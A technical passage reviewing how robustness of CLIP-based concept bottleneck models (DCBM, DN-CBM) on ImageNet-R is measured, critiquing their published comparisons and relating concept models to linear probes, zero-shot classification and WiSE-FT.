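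Changing the list of possible answers can also distort test results outside ImageNet-R. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) traces conflicting conclusions about how well language models with image input classify pictures to differences in how researchers tested them. Multiple-choice questions inflated the results when the wrong options were too easy to rule out. Open questions made the models look worse than they were because their free-form answers were poorly matched to class names.

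The closest evidence for the second effect comes from *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, by Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues. They took models that could already recognise many classes and trained them further on images from a new domain that covered only some of those classes. Accuracy on the absent classes fell sharply because the final scores had become too high for the classes used in training, and a simple correction to the scores restored the accuracy. The network had not forgotten what the absent classes looked like, since it could still tell them from one another. When Mai and colleagues classified images by the nearest class average in the network's internal vectors, accuracy over all the classes went up.

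Besides shortening the list of answers, training on a subset of classes can therefore change both the network's internal vectors and the balance of its scores. This is a reason not to treat a model trained on 200 classes as a 1,000-class model with restricted answers, although the experiment tested further training on a new domain, not a change from photographs to drawings.

Most concept models built on CLIP keep the image encoder frozen, so the choice of training classes cannot change its vectors. It can still change the weights from concepts to classes, and in DCBM it would change the concepts too. DCBM crops regions from 50 photographs of each class and sorts the crops into 2,048 groups, each of which becomes a concept. Using only the 200 classes, a fifth of the total, with the same number of groups would make the concepts finer and more specific to those classes. Prasse and colleagues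 expect this to improve accuracy on ImageNet-R but do not report a result. Accuracy could instead fall if the finer groups captured details of fur or lighting that drawings lack.

### Three measures of the loss

Once the classes and scoring are fixed, there are three common ways to express how much accuracy a model loses on renditions. Let P be its accuracy on the ImageNet-200 photographs and R its accuracy on ImageNet-R.

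- Gap = P − R, in percentage points.
- Retained accuracy = R / P. A model that gets 80% of photographs and 40% of renditions right retains half of its accuracy.
- Effective robustness = R − β(P), where β(P) is the accuracy on renditions that the trend among standard models predicts for a model with accuracy P on photographs.

All three need P and R to cover the same classes with the same possible answers. Using the ResNet-50's accuracy on all of ImageNet for P would reduce its gap from 56.0 to 40.0 points and raise its retained accuracy from 39% to 47%.

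DCBM's published comparison may not use matched classes. Prasse and colleagues report errors for four concept models under the heading ImageNet-200. Three of these match the model's error on all 1,000 ImageNet classes to the decimal, and the fourth differs by exactly one point. Three exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, so the column may well contain errors on all 1,000 classes. If so, the true gaps on matched classes are probably larger than the published ones.

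Zimmerli and colleagues treat a change of style as an attack on the model. They define the attack's success rate as the share of correctly classified images that the model gets wrong after the change. Calculating this rate requires each image before and after the change. ImageNet-R has no such pairs, so they approximate the rate as (P − R) / P, which is 1 minus the retained accuracy.

The approximation is slightly too low. Write s for the true success rate and r for the share of wrongly classified images that become correct after the change. Then

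R = P(1 − s) + (1 − P)r

and therefore

(P − R) / P = s − r(1 − P) / P.

Images that the model gets right only after the change offset some of its losses. Zimmerli and colleagues measured this effect with 36 models and 19 other kinds of change for which they did have pairs. On average, the approximation was 3.09 points below the true rate, but they concluded that it still ranked models consistently.

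Calculating effective robustness also requires the trend relating accuracy on photographs to accuracy on renditions. Two standard networks in Hendrycks and colleagues' results give a rough version. The ResNet-50 got 92.1% of photographs and 36.1% of renditions right, and the ResNeXt-101 got 93.8% and 42.5%. A straight line through these results predicts about 35.7% on renditions for a network that gets 92.0% of photographs right. The ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix matched that photograph accuracy but got 46.8% of renditions right, so its effective robustness is about 11 points. This is close to the 11.2 points that Taori and colleagues report for the same kind of training, although their figure is based on many more models.

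### A smaller gap from a worse model

A classifier that guessed at random among 200 classes would get about 0.5% right on both photographs and renditions, so its gap would be zero and its retained accuracy 100%, even though it would be useless. A weaker form of this problem occurs with a real network.

Adversarial training shrank the ResNet-50's gap by 12.5 points only because it lowered accuracy more on photographs (17.2 points) than on renditions (4.7 points).

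Retained accuracy does not fully solve the problem, as figures calculated from Hendrycks and colleagues' error rates show.

| Model | Photographs correct (%) | Renditions correct (%) | Gap (points) | Retained accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.1 | 36.1 | 56.0 | 39.2 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 74.9 | 31.4 | 43.5 | 41.9 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0 | 46.8 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
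| ResNeXt-101 | 93.8 | 42.5 | 51.3 | 45.3 |

The adversarially trained network has lower retained accuracy than two of the other networks but higher than the ordinary ResNet-50, even though the ResNet-50 classifies more renditions correctly.

Effective robustness can make the adversarially trained network look even better. Its 74.9% accuracy on photographs is far below that of the two networks that set the rough trend, and the straight line through them predicts an accuracy below zero on renditions. Fitting the line to log-odds, ln(A / (1 − A)) for an accuracy A, keeps predictions between 0 and 100%. This line predicts about 12% on renditions, so the network's actual 31.4% would count as 19 points of effective robustness. That figure shouldn't be taken as an estimate, since a line through two strong networks is a poor guide to a much weaker one. But it does show that a model can seem robust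 because the trend predicts such low accuracy for it.

Concept bottleneck models offer readable concepts but are often somewhat less accurate on photographs. If a concept model has a smaller accuracy gap between photographs and renditions than a linear probe on the same encoder, it may be recognizing renditions better or photographs worse. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing the two models' accuracy on renditions directly, with the same classes and the same possible answers.

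## The direct test, DCBM and DN-CBM on ImageNet-R

Prasse and colleagues compared their concept bottleneck model, DCBM, with an earlier one, DN-CBM, on ImageNet-R. Both used the CLIP ViT-L/14 image encoder and learned to classify from photographs of all 1,000 ImageNet classes. DCBM got between 51.5% and 55.4% of the renditions right, depending on how it found its concepts, and DN-CBM got 44.8%. Prasse and colleagues attribute the difference to the concepts, which DCBM takes from the dataset its classifier trains on and DN-CBM takes from a general collection of web images. But the models also differ in other ways, some of which could explain the result.

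### How DCBM works

DCBM's concepts are pieces of pictures. Prasse and colleagues took 50 training photographs of each class, 50,000 in total for ImageNet, and ran an existing segmentation or detection network on each one to pick out regions. They cropped the rectangle around each region and kept it as a candidate concept. A photograph of a zebra might give a head, a leg, the whole animal and a patch of grass.

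Prasse and colleagues used three networks for this step in their main experiments. SAM2 segments the whole image, including the background. Grounding DINO detects things that the user names, and they gave it published lists of part names. Mask R-CNN mostly returns whole objects.

CLIP's image encoder then turns each crop into a vector, and an algorithm called k-means sorts the vectors into groups of similar crops, usually 2,048 of them. The median of each group becomes a concept vector, c_j. If φ(x) is the encoder's vector for a new image x, the image's score on concept j is

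a_j(x) = φ(x) · c_j / ‖c_j‖²

The dot product measures how far the image's vector extends in the direction of the concept's vector, and the division corrects for the latter's length. In an invented example with two coordinates, φ(x) is (0.6, 0.8) and c_j is (0.5, 0.5). The dot product is 0.7 and the squared length of c_j is 0.5, so the score is 1.4.

A linear layer with weights W turns the 2,048 scores into class scores. Training chooses W to minimise

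cross-entropy(W a(x), y) + λ‖W‖₁

Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class y. The second term sums the absolute values of the weights, which pushes many of them to zero, so fewer concepts explain each class. Prasse and colleagues set λ to 0.0001. The encoder and the concept vectors stay fixed, so training on the labels changes only W.

The limit of 50 photographs per class applies only to the search for concepts, and W trains on the full set. The choice of photographs hardly affects accuracy on ImageNet. With Grounding DINO, two different selections of 50 per class led to 77.4% and 77.5%.

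Naming the concepts is an optional last step. The software gives each concept the word whose CLIP text vector is closest to the concept's vector. The names don't affect the prediction, and they can be misleading. For example, one crop whose vector closely matched the word "shower" showed a door.

### How DN-CBM works

DN-CBM also finds its concepts before naming them. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Discover-then-Name*. They used CLIP to turn the roughly 3.3 million web images in the CC3M dataset into vectors, ignoring the captions, and trained a *sparse autoencoder* on those vectors. This is a small network that learns a long list of directions and rebuilds each vector as a sum of just a few of them.

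The autoencoder has an encoding matrix E and a decoding matrix D. The concept scores are

s(x) = ReLU(E φ(x))

where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training minimises

‖D s(x) − φ(x)‖² + λ₁‖s(x)‖₁

The first term is the error in rebuilding CLIP's vector from the scores. The second penalises large scores, so most concepts score zero on any given image. There are far more concepts than coordinates. Rao and colleagues used 8,192 concepts for CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder, whose vectors have 1,024 coordinates.

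Each concept's column in D is a direction in CLIP's space. Rao and colleagues compared this direction with the text vectors of 20,000 common English words and named the concept after the closest word. In one of their examples, an image scores high on "colorful", "spheres" and "fence", and the model classifies it as a ball pit.

Rao and colleagues then froze the autoencoder and trained a linear classifier on s(x), again with a cross-entropy loss and a penalty on the weights. They trained the autoencoder without class labels, so the same concepts can serve several datasets. The trade-off is that the concepts are, by their account, fairly coarse and do not include fine details such as the body parts of birds.

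DN-CBM is nevertheless very accurate on photographs. With ViT-L/14 it got 83.6% of ImageNet right, against 83.9% for a linear probe on the same encoder and 75.3% for zero-shot classification. DCBM got only 77.4% to 77.9%. Radford and colleagues' figures for the linear probe and zero-shot classification, 85.4% and 76.2%, come from a version of the encoder that takes larger images.

### The scores on renditions

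Prasse and colleagues published the first three columns of figures below for ViT-L/14. The last two are calculated from them.

| Model | Photograph error (%) | ImageNet-R error (%) | Gap (points) | Renditions correct (%) | Retained accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DN-CBM | 16.4 | 55.2 | 38.8 | 44.8 | 53.6 |
| DCBM, SAM2 | 21.1 | 48.5 | 27.4 | 51.5 | 65.3 |
| DCBM, Grounding DINO | 22.6 | 47.2 | 24.6 | 52.8 | 68.2 |
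| DCBM, Mask R-CNN | 22.2 | 44.6 | 22.4 | 55.4 | 71.2 |

DCBM did better than DN-CBM on all three measures involving renditions. The important one is accuracy on the renditions themselves, where DCBM led by 6.7 to 10.6 points. Unlike the adversarially trained ResNet-50, DCBM gained more accuracy on renditions than it lost on photographs.

The gap still overstates DCBM's advantage over DN-CBM. With Mask R-CNN, DCBM's gap was 16.4 points smaller than DN-CBM's, but 5.8 of those points came from DCBM making more errors on photographs. With Grounding DINO, the share was larger, at 6.2 of 14.2 points.

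Chance in the choice of test images cannot explain these differences, because with 30,000 renditions the standard error on each model's score is only about 0.3 points. It is harder to tell how much retraining a model would change its score, since the table gives only one figure for each.

### Which photographs the comparison used

The photograph errors probably cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes, not just the 200 in the column's heading, because three of the four match the models' errors on the full dataset. For example, DN-CBM's 16.4% error corresponds to the 83.6% accuracy that Rao and colleagues had already published. The SAM2 figure of 21.1% would also match if it were 22.1%, so it may be a typo. If so, that model's gap should be 26.4 points.

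An experiment in the appendix to the DCBM paper also suggests this. Prasse and colleagues trained DCBM with Grounding DINO on the first 200 classes of ImageNet, and it classified 84.7% of the photographs correctly, an error of 15.3%. These are different classes from the ones in ImageNet-R, and choosing among only 200 classes is easier. Even so, an error of 22.6% would be high for photographs of 200 classes that Hendrycks and colleagues selected partly to avoid confusing pairs. The experiment is also the closest that Prasse and colleagues came to measuring the benefit they expect from 200-class training, but it tested only photographs, not renditions.

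By a rough correction, the gaps might be larger if ImageNet accuracy were measured only on the 200 classes in ImageNet-R. The ordinary ResNet-50's error is 23.9% on all of ImageNet but 7.9% on those classes, about a third as much. If the concept models' errors fell in the same proportion, DN-CBM's gap would grow from 38.8 points to about 50, and the gap for DCBM with Mask R-CNN would grow from 22.4 points to about 37. DN-CBM would then retain about 47% of its accuracy, and DCBM would retain about 60%, down from nearly three quarters.

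This correction assumes that the classes that are easy for a ResNet-50 are also easy for a CLIP model, which may be wrong. The code for DCBM is public, and scoring the models on the right photographs would take little work. Whoever does this could also record whether the models chose from all 1,000 classes or only 200, since this affects the renditions column as well.

### The first version of the test

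DCBM was previously called GCBM, and it did much worse in an earlier test on ImageNet-R. Knab, Prasse and colleagues (2024) ran that test in *Aligning Visual and Semantic Interpretability through Visually Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models*, using CLIP's smaller ResNet-50 encoder and comparing their model with the networks Hendrycks and colleagues had tested.

| Model | Photograph error (%) | ImageNet-R error (%) | Gap (points) |
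|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 7.9 | 63.9 | 56.0 |
| Ordinary ResNet-152 | 6.8 | 58.7 | 51.9 |
| GCBM, SAM2 | 41.8 | 80.3 | 38.5 |
| GCBM, Grounding DINO | 42.6 | 80.5 | 37.9 |
| GCBM, Mask R-CNN | 41.4 | 80.2 | 38.8 |

The concept model got fewer than one rendition in five right, while the ordinary ResNet-50 got more than one in three. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that the concept model is generally less accurate, but they treat its smaller drop in accuracy as evidence that the concepts carry over to new domains. This is poor evidence because the model started with much lower accuracy and kept a smaller share of it, about 34% compared with 39% for the ResNet-50.

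The two sets of rows also seem to use different photographs, although the column heading in this version is only "IN". For the ordinary networks, the figures are errors on the 200 classes. For GCBM, they are close to the 41.3% error reported in the later paper for DCBM on all of ImageNet with the same encoder. When the ordinary ResNet-50 is also measured on all of ImageNet, its gap is 40.0 points, only one or two points more than GCBM's, so most of GCBM's apparent advantage in robustness disappears.

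Comparing the two versions shows how much the encoder matters. With Mask R-CNN supplying the crops, DCBM's accuracy on renditions rose from 19.8% with ResNet-50 to 55.4% with ViT-L/14, a gain of 35.6 points. Replacing DN-CBM with the same kind of DCBM, on the same encoder, gained 10.6 points. Details of the method may have changed between versions, but hardly enough to account for a difference of that size.

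### Are dataset-specific concepts the reason?

Prasse and colleagues write in the published abstract that using dataset-specific concepts instead of general ones makes DCBM better at adapting to new domains. This claim is slightly odd for ImageNet-R, because DCBM's concepts are specific to ImageNet, which contains few drawings or paintings. CC3M comes from the open web and probably contains many more illustrations. If a concept set had to include drawings to work on drawings, DN-CBM should have had the advantage.

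*Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared DCBM and DN-CBM on eleven datasets, using CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder and identical training and test images. DCBM was less accurate on every dataset. On bird species, it scored 59.8% to DN-CBM's 66.6%, and on aircraft types 36.4% to 42.1%. These results are evidence against one possible defence of the claim, which is that concepts cut from ImageNet describe its objects better, whatever their style. A crop of a zebra's head, for example, might be a better guide to a cartoon zebra than a general concept like "striped". If that were right, dataset-specific concepts should also help with photographs, especially where classes differ in small details that a general collection misses. None of the eleven datasets tests a change of style, so specific concepts might still help only there, but that would need some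 explanation.

DCBM's two linear steps combine into a single matrix, as in a linear probe, and the concepts restrict that matrix only if they do not span the encoder's space. ViT-L/14 vectors have 768 coordinates, so 2,048 concept vectors will almost certainly span that space. The concepts therefore affect the result only because the penalty and the training procedure make some choices of W easier to reach than others.

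Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) call this the linearity problem in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*. They trained linear concept models on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, but replaced the concepts with strings of random letters or terms from Roman law. The models were still more than 85% accurate. These concepts were written, but the same algebra applies to DCBM's image crops. Testing DCBM on ImageNet-R with random vectors in place of the crops would show how much the crops contribute there. DN-CBM's two linear steps don't collapse into one because there is a ReLU between them.

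If the concepts barely restrict DCBM, its low accuracy on photographs needs another explanation. With the ResNet-50 encoder, DCBM classified 58.7% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 73.3% for a linear probe and 59.6% for zero-shot classification, which uses no ImageNet labels. Prasse and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the encoder's limited capacity. That cannot fully explain it, because the linear probe uses the same encoder and scores almost 15 points higher. Zhao and colleagues found a similar shortfall in their own runs, with 57.0% for DCBM and 72.6% for the probe.

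A more likely cause is that DCBM's classifier does not fit the training photographs as closely as it could. Prasse and colleagues tried three learning rates and three values of the penalty λ, and chose the smallest of each. In one test on bird species, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 cut accuracy from 79.7% to 69.6%. A penalty smaller than any they tried might have raised accuracy further, and so might longer training.

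This could explain both halves of the comparison with DN-CBM. A classifier that fits photographs less closely has less chance to learn clues that work only in photographs, such as the exact look of fur or a typical background. It would make more mistakes on photographs and might make fewer on drawings. DN-CBM comes within 0.3 points of the linear probe on ImageNet, so it may well have learned any such clues that the probe did. One could test this by training DN-CBM with a heavier penalty until its accuracy on photographs fell to DCBM's level, then comparing the two on renditions. One could also train DCBM until it matched DN-CBM on photographs. If DCBM's advantage on renditions then vanished, the concepts were not the cause.

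The autoencoder may also have hurt DN-CBM directly. It learned to rebuild vectors from CC3M using as few concepts as possible, and the classifier can't use anything it failed to rebuild. Its ReLU also sets weak responses to zero, so if a rough sketch of a zebra produced a weaker response to "striped" than a photograph does, the concept's score could become zero, whereas in DCBM it would only shrink. A concept that responds to cartoons in general might also push the answer towards "comic book", if the model could give that answer. All of this is conjecture, because the published comparison gives only the final error rates.

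### Crops, objects and backgrounds

The best evidence that the choice of concepts matters comes from comparing the three versions of DCBM. They share an encoder, a training set and a type of classifier, and differ only in the network that chose the crops. On photographs, they are almost equally accurate (77.4% to 77.9% on the whole of ImageNet). On renditions, the version with Mask R-CNN is 3.9 points more accurate than the version with SAM2.

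Backgrounds may explain the difference. SAM2 segments the whole scene, so some of its concepts are patches of grass, sky or water, while Mask R-CNN's crops centre on objects. A classifier with many background concepts could learn to associate grass with zebras, which wouldn't help when the zebra is a tattoo or a toy on a shelf. Grounding DINO, which looks for parts of objects, came between the other two, as we would expect if backgrounds were the reason.

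DN-CBM can rely on background concepts. Rao and colleagues trained a version of it, with five concepts per class, to separate landbirds from waterbirds, using photographs in which every landbird appeared over land and every waterbird over water. The landbird concepts included "forest", and the waterbird concepts included "beach" and "canoeing". After they removed the concepts that did not describe birds, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 86.6% on landbirds over water, and from 57.5% to 71.3% on waterbirds over land. If the ImageNet version of DN-CBM also relies on backgrounds, part of its accuracy loss on renditions could come from changed backgrounds rather than style. That would be a reason to learn concepts from image crops instead of whole scenes, whether the crops come from CC3M or ImageNet.

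The ResNet-50 results weaken this explanation, however, because the choice of network made almost no difference with that encoder. The three error rates on ImageNet-R were 80.2%, 80.3% and 80.5%, and SAM2 did slightly better than Grounding DINO. Perhaps the ResNet-50 model was too inaccurate for the difference to show, or perhaps the 3.9-point difference with ViT-L/14 is partly due to variation between training runs. Training each version a few times would show how much the results vary.

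### The missing baselines

The published table compares concept models only with one another. It has no results for a linear probe on ViT-L/14 or for zero-shot classification, though both would have been easy to add, since Prasse and colleagues report them for ordinary photographs. Without these baselines, the table cannot show whether a concept layer helps on renditions.

Two smaller experiments in the paper by Knab and colleagues do include these baselines, though neither uses renditions. One uses MIT-States, a set of photographs of objects in different conditions, such as ripe, unripe and mouldy tomatoes. The model has to name the object, and half of the test set shows objects in conditions absent from training. The concept model got 42.8% to 43.3% right, compared with 37.3% for the linear probe and 48.1% for zero-shot classification.

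The other experiment used ClimateTV, a collection of social media images from which Knab and colleagues took eleven classes, mostly animals. The concept model scored between 81.8% and 87.9%, compared with 84.5% for the probe and 69.7% for zero-shot classification. The test set has only about 130 images, so the best and worst versions of the concept model differ by eight images.

MIT-States is the more informative of the two because its test set differs from the training data in a known way. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the linear probe comes first, DCBM second and zero-shot classification last. On MIT-States, zero-shot classification comes first, DCBM second and the linear probe last. We would expect this if DCBM learns some, but not all, of what a linear probe learns from the training photographs. If the MIT-States order also held on ImageNet-R, CLIP would recognise renditions better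 with no training on ImageNet than with DCBM's concept layer on top.

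## What the pretrained image encoder contributes

Prasse and colleagues' comparison omits two baselines, a linear probe and zero-shot classification. Other papers report both, with scores on ImageNet-R far higher than those of either concept model. The algebra of a linear concept model helps explain what the concepts could still change and when a change of style will alter the model's prediction.

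### A concept model as a linear probe

Let the encoder's vector φ(x) have d coordinates, and make the concept vectors, after any rescaling, the rows of a matrix C. With weights W from concepts to classes, the class scores are

W(Cφ(x)) = (WC)φ(x) = Mφ(x)

A linear probe with weights M would produce the same output as the concept model on every image, whether photograph or drawing. For DCBM on ImageNet with the ViT-L/14 encoder, W is 1,000 by 2,048, C is 2,048 by 768, and M is 1,000 by 768.

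Zero-shot classification has the same form. *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) writes it as a matrix applied to the encoder's vector after that vector is scaled to length one. Each row of the matrix is the text vector for one class, also scaled to length one and divided by a constant. Zero-shot classification, a linear probe and a linear concept model therefore all use the same vector and differ only in the numbers in the matrix M.

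Whether the concepts limit M depends on how many of them are linearly independent. If d of them are, CᵀC has an inverse, and for any M we can choose

W = M(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ

so that WC = M. The concept model can then copy any linear probe exactly. If only r of the concept vectors are independent, with r smaller than d, every row of M has to lie in the r-dimensional space they span. The model then ignores any part of the encoder's vector that is perpendicular to all the concepts. That would help on renditions if the ignored part mostly recorded style, and hurt if it recorded the shape of the animal.

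The smallest concept set that Prasse and colleagues tried had 128 concepts, which would leave at least 640 of ViT-L/14's 768 dimensions unused. Going from their usual 2,048 concepts to 4,096 raised accuracy on ImageNet. Since 2,048 concepts almost certainly spanned all 768 dimensions already, training probably found a better classifier among those already possible.

A narrow bottleneck might lose little accuracy or robustness. Crabbé and colleagues broke the classifier matrices of several CLIP models into directions and removed the least important ones first. Keeping about 20% of the directions was typically enough to preserve both the accuracy and the effective robustness of zero-shot classification. For a 768-dimensional encoder, that would be about 150 directions, though concepts chosen for readability might not span them.

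### What sparsity and a nonlinear step change

When there are more concepts than dimensions, many different weight matrices W give the same M, because adding any matrix N with NC = 0 to W leaves every class score unchanged. In DCBM, the weights for each class can vary along 1,280 dimensions in this way, so two models could produce the same scores for every possible image but explain them with different concepts.

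The penalty on the weights selects the version with the smallest sum of absolute weights. It also affects which M the training finds. An ordinary probe with a penalty on squared weights penalizes weights equally in every direction of the encoder's space. DCBM is still a linear probe, but its penalty is smaller for a class row that can be built from a few concept vectors, so training favours such rows.

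A heavy enough sparsity penalty restricts the model again. If the penalty leaves a class with 20 nonzero weights, that class's row of M must lie in the span of those 20 concept vectors, even if the full list spans the whole space. The strength of the restriction therefore depends on how many weights each class keeps rather than on the length of the concept list.

Yang and colleagues limit the weights differently. They describe applying a softmax to the weights across the concepts, which makes each class score a weighted average of the concept scores, so it can never exceed the highest one. This doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much on photographs. In Prasse and colleagues' table, the model gets 84.0% of ImageNet right, compared with 83.9% for the linear probe.

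DN-CBM's ReLU prevents this reduction to a single matrix. For one image, we can write its class scores as

W S(x) E φ(x)

where E is the autoencoder's encoding matrix and S(x) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each concept that is active and a 0 for each one that is not. The matrix in front of φ(x) therefore changes from image to image. DN-CBM can represent classifiers that no linear probe can, so its robustness could differ from a probe's for reasons that the argument about M does not cover.

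### A change of style as an added vector

Suppose that redrawing a photograph x adds a vector s to the encoder's output, so that φ(x) becomes φ(x) + s. A real change of style shifts the output differently for different images, but this simplification shows when a linear concept model will change its prediction.

In an invented example, the encoder's vector has two coordinates and there are three concepts: stripes at (1, 0), hooves at (0, 1) and mane at (0.6, 0.8). The class "zebra" has weights of 2, 0 and 1 on these concepts, and "horse" has weights of 0, 1 and 1. Multiplying out gives

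M = (2.6, 0.8) for zebra and (0.6, 1.8) for horse.

The difference between these rows is (2, −1). The model's margin for zebra over horse is therefore twice the first coordinate minus the second.

| Image | Added vector s | Encoder's vector | Stripes | Hooves | Mane | Zebra | Horse | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | – | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 2.56 | 1.56 | 1.00 |
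| Cartoon | (−0.3, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.8) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 1.94 | 1.74 | 0.20 |
| Pencil sketch | (−0.4, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.9) | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.76 | 1.86 | −0.10 |
| Embroidery | (0.4, 0.8) | (1.2, 1.4) | 1.20 | 1.40 | 1.84 | 4.24 | 3.24 | 1.00 |

The cartoon removes most of the margin, but the answer stays "zebra". The pencil sketch moves the vector only slightly further and changes the answer to "horse". The embroidery moves it furthest but doesn't change the margin, because its shift s is perpendicular to (2, −1).

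In general, let m_y and m_z be the rows of M for the correct class y and a rival z. The rival overtakes the correct class only if

(m_z − m_y) · s > (m_y − m_z) · φ(x)

The right side is the margin on the photograph, and the left side is how much the change of style shifts the difference between the two scores. With 1,000 classes, the model keeps its answer only if none of the other 999 meets this condition.

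The embroidery also shows why a correct class prediction is weak evidence that the concept scores are right. All three of its concept scores are much higher than the photograph's, but the predicted class stays the same because the changes cancel out.

The example also has two equally valid explanations. The mane vector equals 0.6 times the stripes vector plus 0.8 times the hooves vector, so zebra weights of 2.6 for stripes, 0.8 for hooves and 0 for the mane would give the same scores as the original weights. The absolute values of these weights sum to 3.4, compared with 3 for the original, so the penalty would favour the original.

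Two models on the same frozen encoder receive the same s. If both are linear, a concept model can beat a linear probe on drawings only if its M has a larger margin or responds less to s. Training with readable concepts might produce such an M, but the algebra doesn't guarantee it.

### CLIP's scores without a concept layer

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) reports the missing baselines for a version of CLIP's ViT-L/14 that takes images 336 pixels wide. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly by Radford and colleagues' models and by Wortsman and colleagues' own versions.

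| Classifier on ViT-L/14 (336 pixels) | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, Radford and colleagues | 76.2 | 88.9 | 60.2 |
| Linear probe, Radford and colleagues | 85.4 | 84.2 | 57.4 |
| Zero-shot, Wortsman and colleagues | 76.6 | 89.0 | 60.9 |
| Linear probe, Wortsman and colleagues | 85.2 | 85.3 | 58.7 |
| Whole network trained on ImageNet | 86.2 | 79.8 | 57.9 |

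The zero-shot classifier computes each class's row of M by averaging the text vectors of several captions, such as "a photo of a lemon" and "a picture of a lemon". For the last row of the table, Wortsman and colleagues trained the encoder as well as the classifier.

The linear probe fits M to photographs, which raised accuracy on photographs by about 9 points and lowered it on renditions by about 4 or 5. Training the encoder as well lowered accuracy on renditions by about another 5 points. Zero-shot classification was therefore more accurate on ImageNet-R than either classifier trained on ImageNet. It was also more accurate than the probe on MIT-States.

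### How far the concept models fall short

In the published scores, Radford and colleagues' linear probe beats the best version of DCBM by 29 points on ImageNet-R (84.2% to 55.4%) and DN-CBM by 39 points, but these differences are too large to take at face value.

The larger input images explain very little of the difference in accuracy. With a linear probe on ordinary ImageNet, the 336-pixel encoder is only 1.5 points better than the one in Prasse and colleagues' table, and with zero-shot classification it is 0.9 points better.

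The scoring may explain much more. Wortsman and colleagues probably used restricted scoring for ImageNet-R, which would help to explain why zero-shot CLIP was more accurate on renditions than on ImageNet photographs. Prasse and colleagues seem to have used open scoring. If so, restricting the answers would have to correct about 65% of DCBM's errors and 71% of DN-CBM's for each to match the probe.

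ImageNet-Sketch allows a rough check because it covers all 1,000 classes, so the choice of scoring makes no difference. The linear probe classified 57% to 59% of the sketches correctly, close to DCBM's 51.5% to 55.4% on ImageNet-R. This suggests that a good encoder with a plain classifier can score in the fifties on renditions when it has 1,000 possible answers. It doesn't establish that DCBM would match the probe in a fair test, because the two test sets have different images and classes.

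DN-CBM's score also suggests that the tests differ. DN-CBM nearly matches a linear probe on photographs but falls 39 points behind on renditions, and its ReLU alone is unlikely to explain that gap.

The earlier results with CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder are harder to explain, because two classifiers that use it are almost equally accurate on photographs but differ by 41 points on renditions. *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) reports that zero-shot classification with this encoder gets 60% of ImageNet and 61% of ImageNet-R right. GCBM, the first version of DCBM, got 58.6% of ImageNet right with Mask R-CNN's crops, but only 19.8% of ImageNet-R.

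Open scoring alone may not explain that. The same zero-shot classifier got 35% of ImageNet-Sketch right with all 1,000 classes available, well above GCBM's score on the supposedly easier ImageNet-R. Fitting to ImageNet doesn't seem to be enough to explain it either. When Crabbé and colleagues trained the whole of CLIP's ResNet-50 on ImageNet, its average accuracy on five shifted test sets, including ImageNet-R, fell only from 44% to 43%. GCBM's classifier may have been unusually fragile, or something else in the test may have lowered its score.

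Running a zero-shot classifier and a linear probe through Prasse and colleagues' test code would settle most of this. If the probe also scored about 55%, the concept layer would not have reduced accuracy on renditions. If it scored 84%, the concept layer or its training would have reduced accuracy substantially. Until then, the published scores are no evidence that DCBM's concepts improve on what CLIP's encoder already provides.

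### Why fitting to photographs costs accuracy on renditions

The style vector s is one possible explanation for the probe's losses. Photographs barely vary in style, so training on them barely constrains how M responds to s. M may put a large weight on a direction that records fur texture, and for a pencil sketch without that texture, s has a large component in that direction. The zebra row of the zero-shot classifier comes instead from a text vector, which CLIP's pretraining matched with whatever kinds of zebra pictures appeared with similar captions.

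Wortsman and colleagues measured each classifier's margin, the average difference between its highest and second-highest class scores. The fitted classifier had the larger margin on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but the zero-shot classifier had the larger one on shifted test sets, which fits this account.

They used this to recover the lost accuracy. Their method, WiSE-FT, averages the weights of the two models:

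M(α) = (1 − α)M₀ + αM₁

Here M₀ is the zero-shot matrix, M₁ is the fitted one, and α sets how the two are mixed. When only the classifier has changed, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' class scores, so the more confident classifier can determine the prediction when the two disagree.

In the zebra example, the fitted classifier's difference between the two rows is (2, −1), which gives the pencil sketch a margin of −0.10. Suppose the zero-shot classifier's difference is (1, −0.2). Its margin is 0.68 on the photograph, less than the fitted classifier's 1.00, but 0.22 on the sketch. With α at 0.5, the averaged classifier has margins of 0.84 on the photograph and 0.06 on the sketch, so it classifies both correctly.

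Something similar happened with the real encoder. The table gives the accuracy of Wortsman and colleagues' linear classifiers for several values of α.

| α | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 76.6 | 89.0 |
| 0.05 | 77.6 | 89.2 |
| 0.35 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| 0.50 | 83.7 | 89.6 |
| 0.70 | 85.0 | 88.9 |
| 1 (linear probe) | 85.2 | 85.3 |

At α = 0.5, the averaged classifier kept most of the gain on photographs and was slightly better than zero-shot classification on renditions. Raising α from 0.7 to 1, the fitted classifier, increased accuracy on photographs by 0.2 points but reduced accuracy on renditions by 3.6.

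The mixture at α = 0.05 classified 77.6% of ImageNet images correctly, about the same as DCBM, and 89.2% of ImageNet-R images. A linear classifier on this kind of encoder can therefore do well on renditions even when its accuracy on photographs is low.

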